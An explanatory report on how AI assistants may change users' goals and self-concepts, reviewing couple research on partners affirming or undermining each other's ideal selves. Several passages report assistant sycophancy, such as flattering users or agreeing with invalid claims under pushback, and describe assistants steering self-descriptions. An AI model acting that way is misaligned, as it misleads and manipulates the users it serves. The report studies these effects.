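# When AI assistants reshape their users' goals and self-concepts

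## What does it mean for an assistant to change someone's goals or self-concept?

People use the same AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, to fix a spreadsheet, draft a report and work out whether to leave a job. When they discuss their own lives, they often talk about what they are like and what they want. Over many such conversations, they may come to want different things or describe themselves differently. Psychologists have long studied a similar process in couples, called the Michelangelo phenomenon, in which partners move each other toward or away from the people they would like to be.

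Personal conversations are a small share of what people do with assistants. The clearest current figure comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic randomly sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, narrowed them to about 639,000 from unique users, and ran an automatic classifier over them. Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, meaning that users asked what they should do in their personal lives. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers and 12% about relationships. This definition fits this report's subject only loosely. It includes questions about medication doses, which have little to do with self-image, and excludes an hour of talk about a bad day at work if the user never asks what to do. Claude's users are also not representative of the public.

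Even small shares involve many people, since ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Surveys, which count people rather than conversations, give higher figures. In a February 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026), a fifth of American adults under 30 reported getting emotional support from chatbots. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* found that 27% of adult American internet users had significant social or emotional interactions with AI, which is a broader category. Many of these people probably didn't set out to confide in a chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a common path in which someone working on a task mentions a worry, finds the reply welcome and later comes back for more. In the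 chat logs behind *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), exchanges about relationships and personal reflection took more turns than translation or image requests, so counting conversations probably understates how much time people spend on these exchanges.

### Selves, goals and values

A person's self-concept is their set of beliefs about what they are like, such as "I am patient." It is distinct from self-esteem, which is how good or bad they feel about themselves. Researchers often measure self-concept by asking people to rate themselves on a list of traits. People also differ in how clearly they hold these beliefs. Summarising older research, *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) says that people with an unclear self-concept rely more on outside cues than on self-knowledge when they decide how to act. This would probably make them more open to an assistant's influence.

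In his 1987 self-discrepancy theory, the psychologist E. Tory Higgins proposed that people compare their actual self with an ideal self and an ought self. The actual self consists of the traits, skills and habits a person believes they have now, and the ideal self consists of those they would like to have. The ought self is the person they think duty, or other people, require them to be. Higgins linked a gap between actual and ideal to disappointment and sadness, and a gap between actual and ought to guilt and anxiety. *AI Twin* (2026), a study of English learners who practise speaking with an improved AI copy of themselves, builds on the theory's claim that people are motivated to bring their actual self closer to the future selves they imagine.

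*The Sign Estimator* (2025) reproduces survey answers that show how these selves can differ. Asked about the person they would like to be, one respondent described having more patience and self-control. When the survey asked about the person they ought to be, they mentioned sometimes putting off the dishes even though their husband works twelve-hour days. Yet they wrote of their actual self, "I would put everyone's needs before mine every time," which seems to conflict with putting off the dishes. The actual self is what a person believes about themselves, and that belief can be wrong.

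A goal is something a person has decided to work toward, such as passing an exam or speaking up in Monday's meeting. A value is a broader standard of what matters, such as honesty, security or independence. People use their values to choose among goals. Most people care about nearly all the common values to some degree, so researchers mainly study value priorities, the weight a person gives each value relative to the others.

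Some parts of a person's goals and self-concept change faster than others. Value priorities and broad beliefs about one's own traits normally change over years, often after a major event such as becoming a parent or changing careers. Goals for the week change quickly, as does the part of the self-concept a person has in mind at a given moment. The same woman can feel shy at a party and commanding in a courtroom. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a related distinction between present intent, which is what a user asks for in a particular instruction, and a stable preference. A shift that appears right after a conversation may involve only the goals and self-perceptions that change quickly.

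Philosophers disagree about whether people have a settled self for an assistant to disturb. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) contrast a stable, enclosed self that has fixed interests with a relational self whose preferences arise in dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools. They favour the relational view. If they are right, an assistant's influence on someone's aims is not alarming in itself, because something or someone has always influenced them, but the kind of influence matters a great deal. Researchers can measure change without resolving this dispute, as long as people's beliefs and priorities remain stable long enough to compare.

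Lena, an imaginary accountant, talks to an assistant most evenings and wants to be more assertive. In Higgins's terms, her actual self is someone who agrees too readily, and her ideal self is someone who says what she thinks and turns down work that is not hers. But her ought self may be someone who keeps saying yes, if her colleagues and family have come to count on it.

### How developers train an assistant, and what it stores about a user

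*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three standard stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from selected examples of requests and good answers. In preference alignment, people compare answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to train a preference model, which predicts what people will like, and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. What the people comparing answers enjoy reading can therefore affect how the assistant answers everyone.

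The obvious worry is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Many researchers have blamed preference alignment for it, but the evidence for that is weaker than its popularity suggests. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. Before preference alignment, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it, and the stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices between answers. Overall, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The results were more divided in a situation relevant to someone like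 Lena, where a user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Voters on the public site Chatbot Arena then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a dataset built to capture diverse values leaned slightly against it. So the preference for agreement depends on who is judging and on the subject.

An assistant can also carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. This doesn't require changing the trained model, because the software stores notes and puts some of them before the user's next message. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a design that draws on reverse-engineered accounts of the leading chatbots. It places a core profile of the user first, then summaries of past sessions, then notes by topic. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), some products record what the user said, while others also record what the system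 concluded about the user. For example, the first kind might store "Lena turned down a request on Tuesday," and the second might also store "Lena avoids conflict."

Such notes affect the assistant's answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of a synthetic user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. *When History Overrides Intent* describes another risk, "relational schema lock-in," in which an assistant's existing picture of a user can make it harder for that user to change direction. Lena could face this risk because most of her file would describe the woman she no longer wants to be.

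### Routes of influence

An assistant can affect someone's goals through the options it raises. If Lena describes a colleague who keeps handing her work late, the assistant might offer wording for a refusal, or suggest talking to her manager, looking for a new job or being patient. If it raises the same option night after night, that option will start to look like the natural one. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on AI and the self, asks whether users in this position are pursuing a future they have considered and chosen, or one that the system has made convincing. The two could feel much the same to the user.

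An assistant can also change people's self-concepts through the words it gives them to describe themselves. Lena may have thought she was being helpful when she stayed late at the office, but after reading the phrase "people-pleaser" a few times, she sees those evenings as symptoms of a problem. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) compares the assistant to a mirror that returns descriptions instead of images, and suggests that users may build these descriptions into their understanding of themselves. However, users don't accept every description. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined how people react when an AI rewords their negative thoughts in more constructive terms, a technique borrowed from therapy. Their reactions depended on how closely the new wording matched their own sense of who they were, and wording close to their existing outlook felt validating. A small redescription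 would therefore be easier to absorb than a large one, but also harder to notice.

Praise and criticism affect self-concept more directly. Anthropic's classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. In one case, a user sought approval for their writing and then asked for an estimate of their intelligence, and an older Claude model gave an excessively flattering reply. *Rewriting the Self* points out that a sycophantic system would also go along with a user's negative thoughts. If Lena insists that she is hopeless at standing up for herself, an assistant that gives way under pressure will agree with her. Anthropic found more sycophancy in conversations where users pushed back (18%, against 9% where they did not).

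*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) warns that after sustained use, people's self-concepts can drift toward the personality traits of the chatbot they talk to, without their noticing. For Lena, who wants to be less accommodating, this drift would be counterproductive, since assistants tend to be courteous, patient and eager to accommodate.

Finally, an assistant can do work for the user. It might write Lena's reply to the colleague, and then the reply after that. Whether users learn anything from this seems to vary. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews in which about half of the participants saw little or no effect on their relationships from AI help with their messages, and most of that half wanted to keep using it anyway. Others found that it helped a great deal and tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to manage on their own. These are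 self-reports, and nobody checked them against the participants' messages.

Schiller and colleagues raise a difficulty with this kind of help. A common standard for a good assistant is that it acts within the user's expectations, so that users can recognise its actions as something they would or could have done themselves. That standard is sensible for booking a table, but for Lena it means an email in her usual apologetic style. A different style may serve her better, but she may then feel that the email "does not sound like me", as the applicant in *AI-Mediated Self* feels about an AI-assisted essay. Her job raises the same issue. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* argues that people who move from doing the work to overseeing an AI can lose skills and, with them, part of their professional identity, so an accountant who only checks the machine's figures may start to wonder what sort of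 accountant she is.

### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose that after a year Lena reports a smaller gap between who she is and who she would like to be. She may have kept the same ideal and moved closer to it, by turning down work that isn't hers and disagreeing openly in meetings.

The gap may also have closed because her ideal changed. After many conversations about the value of tact, she no longer much wants to be assertive. This could be wisdom, if she took the old ideal from a management book and it never suited her, but an assistant could also have talked her out of something she cared about. The gap would instead have grown if she had come to want to run the firm, even if she had also become bolder.

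It is also possible that only her self-description has changed. The assistant has called her firm and clear so often that she now rates herself as assertive, yet she still stays late to finish the colleague's work. Someone can also pick up an unflattering label and rate themselves lower while behaving as before. A new description may be more accurate than the old one, and it may lead to new behaviour, since a woman who thinks of herself as assertive might be readier to try saying no.

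Lena would answer a single question about the gap the same way in all three cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need at least separate records of her ideal and actual selves, each taken more than once, and some evidence of her behavior that doesn't come from Lena or the assistant.

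## How do close partners move each other toward their ideal selves?

Suppose Lena wants to be more assertive, and her husband, Daniel, knows this. At dinner with friends, he brings up the time she made their landlord return a deposit, and she tells the story well. After enough evenings like that, she may find it easier to speak up in Monday's meeting. Drigotas, Rusbult and colleagues (1999), in *Close partner as sculptor of the ideal self*, named this process the Michelangelo phenomenon, after Michelangelo's description of sculpting as releasing a figure already inside the stone. Daniel is the sculptor, and the figure is the person Lena herself would like to be.

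### The steps of the model

The process starts with perceptual affirmation, meaning Daniel sees Lena in ways that fit her ideal self. According to *The Michelangelo Phenomenon*, a review by Rusbult, Finkel and Kumashiro (2009), he may do this deliberately, by thinking about what she is aiming for and judging her lapses kindly. He may also do it without thinking, if they value the same things and he has faith in her.

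Behavioural affirmation follows when Daniel acts in ways that bring out the behaviour Lena is aiming for. He might praise her for refusing a request or help her plan a difficult conversation. Rusbult, Kumashiro and colleagues (2009) add less obvious methods in *The Part of Me That You Bring Out*. He could steer her into situations where speaking up pays off, treat her as though she were already assertive, or be assertive himself, giving her someone to copy. He can do this without either of them noticing.

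Lena then moves toward her ideal. At first she only adjusts to the occasion, as she did at the dinner. With repetition, the adjustment becomes a habit and eventually a stable trait.

The last step is well-being, both Lena's and the couple's. Most people want to grow, so Lena should become more satisfied with her life as she gets closer to her ideal, and she should value the relationship that helped her. Researchers usually measure couple well-being by asking about trust, affection and agreement on important matters, or by checking whether the couple stay together. Affirmation may also help the relationship directly, since Lena could appreciate Daniel's support even when she makes no progress.

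A partner can also move someone away from their ideal self. Daniel might be indifferent to Lena's ideal or criticise it. He might also promote his own ideal for her, which is called Pygmalion influence.

### Where the model came from

Drigotas and colleagues combined three older lines of research, including Higgins's work on the ideal self and research on behavioural confirmation, which supplied the mechanism. In behavioural confirmation, people's expectations of someone affect how they treat that person, and the treatment brings out the expected behaviour. *To Think or to Do* (Kumashiro, Rusbult and colleagues, 2007) describes this as creating opportunities for some behaviours while inhibiting others. If Daniel thinks of Lena as timid, he may answer questions for her at parties, which gives her few chances to act differently.

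Behavioural confirmation can happen with any expectation, whether or not the other person welcomes it. Drigotas and colleagues added a way to judge this influence, by asking whether the expectation fits that person's own ideal.

The third line was interdependence theory, which explains why partners should matter more than other people. Two people who depend on each other have to adapt to each other often and in many areas of life. A stranger who finds Lena timid affects her for one evening. Daniel's view of her comes up when they discuss money, her mother and where to go on holiday. Friends, relatives and coworkers can also affirm someone's ideals, but Rusbult and colleagues expect the strongest and most lasting effects where people depend on each other most.

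### How researchers measure affirmation and movement

Most of the evidence comes from short questionnaires. *Does Michelangelo Care About Age?* (Bühler, Weidmann and colleagues, 2018) used German translations of the 1999 scales. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 5. Five measured perceptual affirmation, for example that the partner "regards me as the sort of person I would most like to become," and five measured behavioural affirmation, for example that the partner acts in ways that let the person be their best self.

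Bühler and colleagues asked participants to name up to four qualities of their ideal self, such as "calm," "helpful" or "successful." Participants then rated their movement on each quality from 1 (moved away) through 4 (unchanged) to 7 (moved closer). The average rating was about 5, so people typically thought they had moved slightly closer to their ideal.

For this question, participants rated how far they had moved as a result of being in the relationship, so their answers combine a report of change with their own theory of what caused it. The answers also rely on memory, because the researchers didn't record people's actual and ideal selves at two points in time and calculate whether the gap had narrowed. We therefore can't tell from the answers whether people's behaviour, ideals or self-descriptions changed. Anyone who put these statements to users of an AI assistant would face the same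 difficulty.

### What the couple studies found

Drigotas and colleagues ran four studies in 1999, with different kinds of participants and methods, and found strong associations between perceived affirmation and movement toward the ideal self. In one study, they recruited pairs of friends. One friend, the target, rated how affirming their dating partner was and how well they themselves were doing at their own goals. The other friend answered the same questions about the target. When these observers described the partner as highly affirming, targets tended to report more movement. Rusbult and colleagues call these associations sizeable but don't give a figure.

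The friends' ratings make this better evidence than a single questionnaire, where the target's cheerful mood could raise both ratings. But people learn about a friend's relationship largely from that friend. If Lena often tells her friend how supportive Daniel is, the friend's rating will partly repeat Lena's.

Rusbult and colleagues' 2009 studies of ideal similarity give more detailed figures. They mainly wanted to know whether people do better with a partner who already has the qualities they want for themselves, but they also measured affirmation and movement. For the first study, they recruited 187 couples around Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had recently moved in together, become engaged or married, or who planned to do so soon. Each person listed the six most important parts of their ideal self, with answers ranging from "finish my masters" to "be a more selfless person." The couples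 then spent six minutes on camera discussing one of each person's ideals. Afterwards, the partners watched the recordings in separate rooms and rated the conversations. Trained coders rated them too.

The second study covered 137 couples at a later stage of the same project. This time 191 friends also filled in questionnaires, and the participants kept a diary for eight days. The table shows the association between affirmation and movement for each kind of measurement.

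| Measurement | Who rated both affirmation and movement | Association (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, questionnaire | The person | .26 |
| Study 1, recorded conversation | The person | .57 |
| Study 1, recorded conversation | Trained coders | .60 |
| Study 2, questionnaire | The person | .37 |
| Study 2, questionnaire | A friend | .48 |
| Study 2, eight-day diary | The person | .47 |

A β of .26 means that people one standard deviation above average in affirmation were about a quarter of a standard deviation above average in movement toward their ideal selves. Rusbult and colleagues found an average association of .44 between affirmation and movement across their first three studies, and of .35 between movement and couple well-being.

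The larger figures in the table are less impressive than they look. After watching the recording, participants rated whether their partner "said and did things that helped me move closer to my goal," and then whether they had moved closer to attaining the goal. Anyone who agrees with the first statement has nearly agreed with the second. The diary had the same problem. The coders judged movement by whether the person seemed motivated to attain the goal at the end of the conversation. That is a sensible measure after six minutes, but it isn't movement toward an ideal self. The questionnaire figures of .26 and .37 are probably a better guide.

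Rusbult and colleagues also compared the two partners' answers. When one partner reported receiving more affirmation, the other tended to report that the first had moved closer to their own ideals. This makes it less likely that the whole association comes from how one person fills in questionnaires, though partners in a happy couple may both give overly positive answers.

The association is smaller in a broader sample. Bühler, Weidmann and colleagues surveyed 505 Swiss adults aged 18 to 90, whose relationships had lasted 20 years on average. Behavioural affirmation and movement correlated at .22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The correlation for perceptual affirmation was .13. Older participants reported less affirmation than younger ones but about as much movement, so a partner's affirmation is probably only one of several things that help people approach their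 ideals.

The evidence on personal well-being is mixed. *The Michelangelo phenomenon and personal well-being* (Drigotas, 2002) surveyed people in dating relationships and found that the parts of the model were strongly associated with personal well-being, even after adjusting for relationship satisfaction. In the Swiss sample, the same adjustment removed most of the association with life satisfaction. Behavioural affirmation no longer predicted life satisfaction, and movement toward the ideal self did so in only one of two analyses. Perhaps affirmation is just one of many reasons people in good relationships are happier.

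### What affirming partners do

In their second study, Rusbult and colleagues tested six possible explanations of how partners help. People reported more movement toward their ideal selves when their partner believed in their potential, was skilled at affirming them and challenged them, and each of these three predicted movement independently of the other explanations. Being dedicated to the person's goals, offering strategies and being responsive did not improve the prediction further. The result for skill is almost circular, because one of the statements measuring it was that the partner is effective at helping the person move closer to their ideal self. The result for challenge is more informative, because it suggests that affirming someone's ideals is different from approving of whatever they do. For example, if Lena agrees to take on a colleague's work again, Daniel affirms her ideal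 by asking her why.

Partners who already had the qualities a person wanted also tended to be more affirming (β = .23). If Daniel were assertive, he would know which tactics work and might care more about Lena's goal. People with such partners reported more movement toward their ideal selves even after Rusbult and colleagues accounted for affirmation, possibly because they copied their partners. The researchers note that this could make partners more alike, as each acquires qualities the other already has, but they did not test whether it did.

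### Support for a person's own ideals, compared with general positivity

Enhancement, which means seeing or treating someone more favourably than they see themselves, is also associated with happier relationships, so affirmation might just be a form of being nice. In their review, Rusbult and colleagues describe a study that the researchers behind the model ran to separate affirmation from enhancement.

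Participants rated 25 personal attributes, such as warm or cold and talkative or reserved, in three ways. They rated how desirable each attribute was for people of their age and sex, how far it belonged to their own ideal self, and how far their partner's thoughts and actions promoted it. For each participant, the researchers then calculated two correlations across the 25 attributes:

- affirmation = the correlation between the ratings of the person's ideals and the ratings of what the partner promoted;
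- general positivity = the correlation between the ratings of social desirability and the ratings of what the partner promoted.

Lena might say that assertiveness is central to her ideal self, and that people expect a woman her age to be warm, though she isn't trying to become warmer. If Daniel encourages her assertiveness and pays no special attention to her warmth, and follows the same pattern with the other attributes, he will score high on affirmation and low on general positivity. If he keeps praising her warmth and ignores her wish to be assertive, he will score low on affirmation and high on general positivity.

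Affirmation predicted both movement toward the ideal self and couple well-being, but general positivity predicted neither. So a partner's favourable treatment seems to help most when it concerns qualities the person wants to have. In the review's example, a woman who wants to get fit may enjoy hearing that she has good taste in clothes, but she gains more when her partner supports her exercise plan.

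The method is limited because each participant supplied all 75 ratings, and people in happy relationships may assume that their partner encourages whatever they themselves care about. Personal ideals also overlap with social norms. When Bühler, Finkenauer and Grob (2020), in *A dyadic personality perspective on the Michelangelo phenomenon*, sorted the ideals of 163 Swiss couples by personality trait, both women and men most often named qualities related to agreeableness, such as being helpful or loyal. Almost everyone approves of these qualities, so for many people the two scores would rise and fall together, and the comparison depends on people with more unusual ideals.

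In their ideal-similarity paper, Rusbult and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They measured general support, for example by asking whether the partner supported the person in pursuing a goal, and entered it alongside affirmation in the same analyses. General support predicted couple well-being (β = .59 and .28, depending on the measure) but had almost no association with movement (−.05 and .04). Affirmation predicted both. Wording could partly explain the difference, since the affirmation statements mentioned moving closer to the goal and the support statements did not. Still, people evidently distinguish between a partner's general support and help in moving toward a goal.

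### Why an affirming partner also needs an accurate picture

Verification means seeing or treating someone in ways that match how they see their actual self. It is associated with greater couple well-being, even when the person has a negative view of themselves. People with low self-esteem also tend to have better relationships when their partner sees them as they see themselves.

Verification seems to conflict with affirmation. If Lena believes she is timid and wants to be assertive, Daniel can't literally regard her as both. Rusbult and colleagues reply that partners can both affirm and verify in practice, and that each contributes separately to the outcomes in the model. They explain this by returning to the sculptor, who has to know the flaws in the block as well as the figure inside it. If Daniel has noticed that Lena loses her thread when interrupted, he can suggest that she write down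 her main point before the meeting. If he thought she was already fearless, he might tell her to confront the head of the firm, and a bad experience there could set her back.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers have worded affirmation. In one of the ideal-similarity studies, students rated whether their partner treated them as if they already had the qualities of their ideal self. That is close to enhancement, and would be hard to combine with an accurate view of someone far from their ideal. In another study, participants rated whether their partner believed they could become the person they were striving to be. A partner can believe that and still see exactly where the person stands now. The second version was one of the three explanations that independently predicted movement, but none of these studies compared the two versions directly.

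The published evidence for combining affirmation with verification is thinner than the explanation suggests. In 2009, Rusbult and colleagues cited an unpublished manuscript for the claim that the two are compatible. *The Part of Me That You Bring Out* provides indirect support. People whose partners resembled their actual selves reported more affirmation (β = .17), even after the researchers controlled for resemblance to the ideal self. They were also more likely to say that their partner challenged them and offered good strategies. Someone who shares Lena's shyness may know from experience which advice is realistic. But a partner can resemble someone without seeing them accurately, so this finding supports the explanation without testing it.

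### Does affirmation cause the movement?

Daniel's encouragement may have made Lena more assertive. But she may have changed because of a new manager and then given Daniel some of the credit. He may also have become more encouraging once he saw her making progress. Or she may be an optimist who thinks well of both her husband and her own development. Each of these would produce an association between a partner's affirmation and movement toward the ideal self.

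One study observed how partners responded to each other's goals before asking whether those goals had been achieved. Rusbult and colleagues report that they filmed married couples discussing a goal related to each person's ideal self. Trained coders rated how affirming the partner was, giving higher ratings for helping to clarify plans and offering assistance, and lower ratings for criticising the goal. Four months later, the researchers asked participants whether they had achieved their goals. Those with more affirming partners were more likely to say yes.

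This design has clear advantages. Outsiders rated the affirmation before anyone knew the outcome, and achieving a specific goal is more concrete than a general sense of progress. However, the review doesn't give the number of couples or the size of the effect, and it cites the study as an unpublished manuscript. A partner may also be more encouraging about a goal that already looks achievable.

The review cites three other unpublished manuscripts, including a long-term study of married couples and an experiment on attraction to potential dates. The long-term findings were probably never published in full. Madoka Kumashiro co-wrote all four manuscripts and the 2018 Swiss paper, yet that paper cited an older review, and none of the manuscripts, as longitudinal support for the model. Until full reports are available, the result at four months deserves less weight than its design would otherwise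 justify.

The best published evidence over time is in the fourth of the ideal-similarity studies, which had two parts. In one, Rusbult and colleagues questioned 103 of the North Carolina couples twice, six months apart. In the other, 69 first-year students at Northwestern University answered questions every two weeks for six months. The researchers predicted later movement from earlier affirmation while holding earlier movement constant:

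later movement = a + b × earlier movement + c × earlier affirmation

If c is above zero, people who felt more affirmed at the earlier point later reported more movement than their earlier answers would suggest. The estimates of c were .14 for the couples and .11 for the students. Both were statistically significant but much smaller than the .44 found when everything was measured at about the same time. Some of that drop is normal, because holding earlier answers constant leaves less to explain. In the final step of the model, movement did not significantly predict later changes in couple well-being in either group, although the result was close to significant among the students.

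Even these estimates don't settle whether affirmation causes movement toward the ideal self. Some people may be consistently well supported and hopeful about their progress. A single earlier rating captures that hopefulness imperfectly, so earlier affirmation can predict the later rating even if it had no effect on it. Rusbult and colleagues also report that people's answers changed too little over six months for them to test the full chain from similarity through affirmation to movement.

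People's own personalities are a plausible alternative explanation. In the four-year Swiss study of 163 couples, Bühler, Finkenauer and Grob measured personality at the start, but affirmation and movement toward the ideal self only at the end. People who were more extraverted at the start later reported more of both, with coefficients between .13 and .20. More agreeable people reported more movement but not more affirmation. The researchers found no reliable sign that one partner's traits affected how much affirmation or movement the other reported. If affirming partners were the main cause of movement, one might expect the partner's personality to matter more.

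The earlier findings of Kumashiro and colleagues can also be read in two ways. They studied couples over two stages of a five-stage project, apparently the same North Carolina one. People high in "locomotion," who like to get moving on their goals, reported more affirmation and more movement toward their ideal selves. People high in "assessment," who spend more time comparing and criticising their options, reported less of both. The researchers concluded that some people are easier to sculpt. But people high in locomotion might make progress with any partner, or without one.

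The Swiss couple study sometimes raises doubt because affirmation did not significantly predict movement toward the ideal self. The analysis covered 113 couples, and the estimate for behavioural affirmation was .16 (95% confidence interval −.05 to .37). That range includes both zero and the .26 from the first North Carolina questionnaire. The researchers suggest that averaging each person's four ideals may have hidden movement toward one and away from another. Another likely reason for the non-significant result is that they entered perceptual and behavioural affirmation together. People who score high on one nearly always score high on the other, so their separate effects are hard to estimate.

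This result also isn't independent of the 2018 survey of 505 adults, which found a significant association, because both papers draw on the last stage of the same Swiss project. They are better read as two analyses of overlapping data. Both found a small positive association, but they differ in how precisely they can measure it. Although the project lasted four years, neither paper can show that affirmation led to later movement, because the researchers measured each only once.

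In the one published experiment in this group, conducted in Amsterdam, Rusbult and colleagues asked 160 people, mostly students, to imagine meeting someone at a party. They varied whether this person resembled the participant's actual self and whether the person had qualities the participant would like to have. Participants who imagined someone close to their ideal self expected that person to be more affirming, and thought they would be better able to move toward their ideals in that person's company. The second effect was larger, accounting for roughly a quarter of the variation in answers. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions must have caused the difference. But the effect was on expectations about an imaginary person after five minutes, and the researchers varied how similar that person was to the participant's actual and ideal selves, not how affirming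 the person was.

Newer work has extended the model more than it has tested whether a partner's affirmation moves people toward their ideal selves. In *Sculpting Narcissus*, Gloor, Kumashiro and Morf (2025) surveyed three samples of 107, 212 and 213 couples. They asked whether feeling affirmed makes people high in grandiose narcissism, who are confident and want others' admiration, more committed to their relationships. Feeling affirmed did seem to offset the lower commitment that otherwise goes with the trait, but no such pattern appeared for vulnerable narcissism, which involves more insecurity. The study adds to the evidence that people value partners who seem to serve their ideals, including ideals that others might find unattractive. They treat movement toward the ideal self as a possible influence on commitment, so the study leaves open whether affirmation produces that movement.

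Within-person comparisons would help because they hold a person's general optimism constant. Researchers would check whether Lena makes more progress after weeks when Daniel is more encouraging than usual. The eight-day diaries could have supported a short version of this test, but Rusbult and colleagues averaged each person's answers into a single score, which removed the differences between days. An even stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would randomly assign some partners to practise affirming each other's ideals and then use evidence from other people to see who had changed months later.

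## How do close partners pull each other away from their ideal selves?

Daniel's closeness to Lena gives him many chances to hold her back as well as to help her become more assertive. Rusbult and colleagues conclude from their 2009 studies that people move further from their ideals when their partners work against those ideals. But their evidence supports only the weaker claim that people with less affirming partners report less movement toward their ideals. This would also happen if those people were progressing slowly rather than going backwards.

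### Pygmalion influence

Pygmalion influence is when one partner tries to bring out what they want in the other, regardless of who the other wants to be. It is named after the mythical sculptor who carved a statue of his ideal woman and fell in love with it.

Rusbult and colleagues use the term strictly for a partner who promotes the ideal he holds for himself. Suppose Daniel would love to be unflappable and thinks calm is obviously good. He is therefore warm when Lena lets a slight pass, and he changes the subject when she is about to complain. This is the same behavioural confirmation that makes affirmation work, but it moves Lena toward Daniel's ideal instead of her own. The term extends naturally to a partner who has an ideal for her in particular. In either case, he may sincerely believe that he knows what is good for her.

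Rusbult and colleagues report that Pygmalion influence is associated with lower personal and couple well-being on a range of measures. However, their review gives no figures and doesn't describe how they measured it. Their citation could refer to either of two entries in their reference list, the published paper on ideal similarity or an unpublished manuscript about married couples. Without the size of the association, this is thin support for an idea this important to the theory.

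A researcher could adapt the 25-attribute method by correlating Daniel's ideals with the qualities he promotes in Lena. The raw correlation would be misleading, though, because a couple can share an ideal. If both want to be more patient, Daniel affirms Lena's ideal by following his own. The Swiss couples mostly named agreeable qualities such as helpfulness, so this overlap must be common. A fair test would measure both partners' ideals and focus on the attributes where they differ. It would also have to account for the possibility that people already unhappy in a relationship are quicker to feel that their partner wants them to be someone else.

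### The Manhattan effect

Daniel might accept Lena's ideal completely and still stop helping once it threatens something he values. *The Manhattan Effect* (Hui, Finkel and colleagues, 2014) named this pattern after Woody Allen's 1979 film *Manhattan*. In the film, Isaac, a 42-year-old writer, is casually dating Tracy, who is still at high school. When she wins a place at a school in London, he tells her it is a marvellous opportunity. Later he decides he wants a serious relationship with her and begs her not to go.

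Commitment here means being attached to a partner, thinking long-term about the relationship and intending to stay. Earlier research had consistently found that committed people do more for their partners, even at a cost to themselves. Hui and colleagues predicted that commitment would stop increasing support when the partner's interests conflicted with the relationship's, because in the situations those studies covered, helping the partner also helped the relationship.

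In one study, 205 American adults listed their ten most important goals and rated how much each one served them, their partner and their relationship. In another, both members of 115 couples around Chicago answered questions on their phones up to six times a day for a week. Goals that served the partner usually served the relationship too (correlations of .67 and .82). When the researchers statistically separated serving the partner from serving the relationship, more committed people gave extra priority and effort to goals that served the relationship, but not to goals that served only the partner.

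Conflicts between a partner's personal interests and the relationship are fairly common. In a pilot study, 73 people listed 354 recent conflicts with their partners and classed about a fifth of them as this kind. Hui and colleagues then ran four studies comparing milder threats to the relationship with more serious ones. The table shows how strongly commitment predicted support for the partner's interests in each study. A positive number means more committed people were more supportive.

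| What participants considered | People | Lower threat (β) | Higher threat (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An imagined training course for the partner's hobby, either nearby or abroad | 157 | .31 | −.15 |
| A real, unresolved conflict from the past two weeks | 51 | .48 | −.26 |
| The partner's actual goals each day, in a ten-day diary | 131 | .07 | −.03 |
| The partner's most important activities, imagined as carrying a very low risk of a breakup or making one almost certain | 81 | .30 | −.24 |

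The figures for lower threat were all statistically significant, though the diary figure only barely, and none of the figures for higher threat were. So under a serious threat, committed people were about as unsupportive as everyone else, and these four studies don't show that they were worse.

The link between commitment and encouragement reversed only when Hui and colleagues asked 144 people to imagine that their partner would have to end the relationship to keep up the partner's three most important activities. More committed people were then less willing to encourage those activities (r = −.38).

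To test whether commitment caused this, the researchers first had 76 people answer short questions. One group listed reasons to stay with their partner for life, and the other listed reasons not to commit and ways it would be nice to stay single. The first group then gave less support to activities that would end the relationship, averaging 4.89 on a seven-point scale against 5.47. But 4.89 is still above the midpoint, so even this group leaned against telling their partner to give the activities up. There was also no neutral group, so thinking about single life may have made the second group more supportive. The effect was no stronger among people who thought their partner would choose the activities over them, which counts against retaliation as the explanation.

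Committed people in these studies don't seem to have been simply selfish. In the diary study, Hui and colleagues also asked whether the partner's goals caused difficulties for the participants themselves. On days when those difficulties were greater than usual, people who felt more committed gave more support. A committed Daniel should therefore put up with doing more of the housework because of Lena's new firmness, but his commitment may no longer help her if that firmness leads her to apply for a job in another city.

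In the final study, 82 people considered giving up their own and their partner's activities. After thinking about reasons to stay, they were less willing to protect both people's outside activities, such as work or watching films, at the relationship's expense (1.79 versus 2.81 out of 7). This difference disappeared when the relationship could no longer provide things that depended on it, such as dates or sex. Commitment seems to lead people to protect a relationship that still gives the couple what they want.

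The most serious threats in these studies were all imaginary, and every measure of support was a self-report. In the diary study, the pattern appeared when a person felt more committed than usual that day, but not when the researchers used commitment measured at the start. If anything, that result ran the other way. The evidence is therefore good that a threat can cancel the extra support that usually comes with commitment, but weaker that committed partners actively get in the way.

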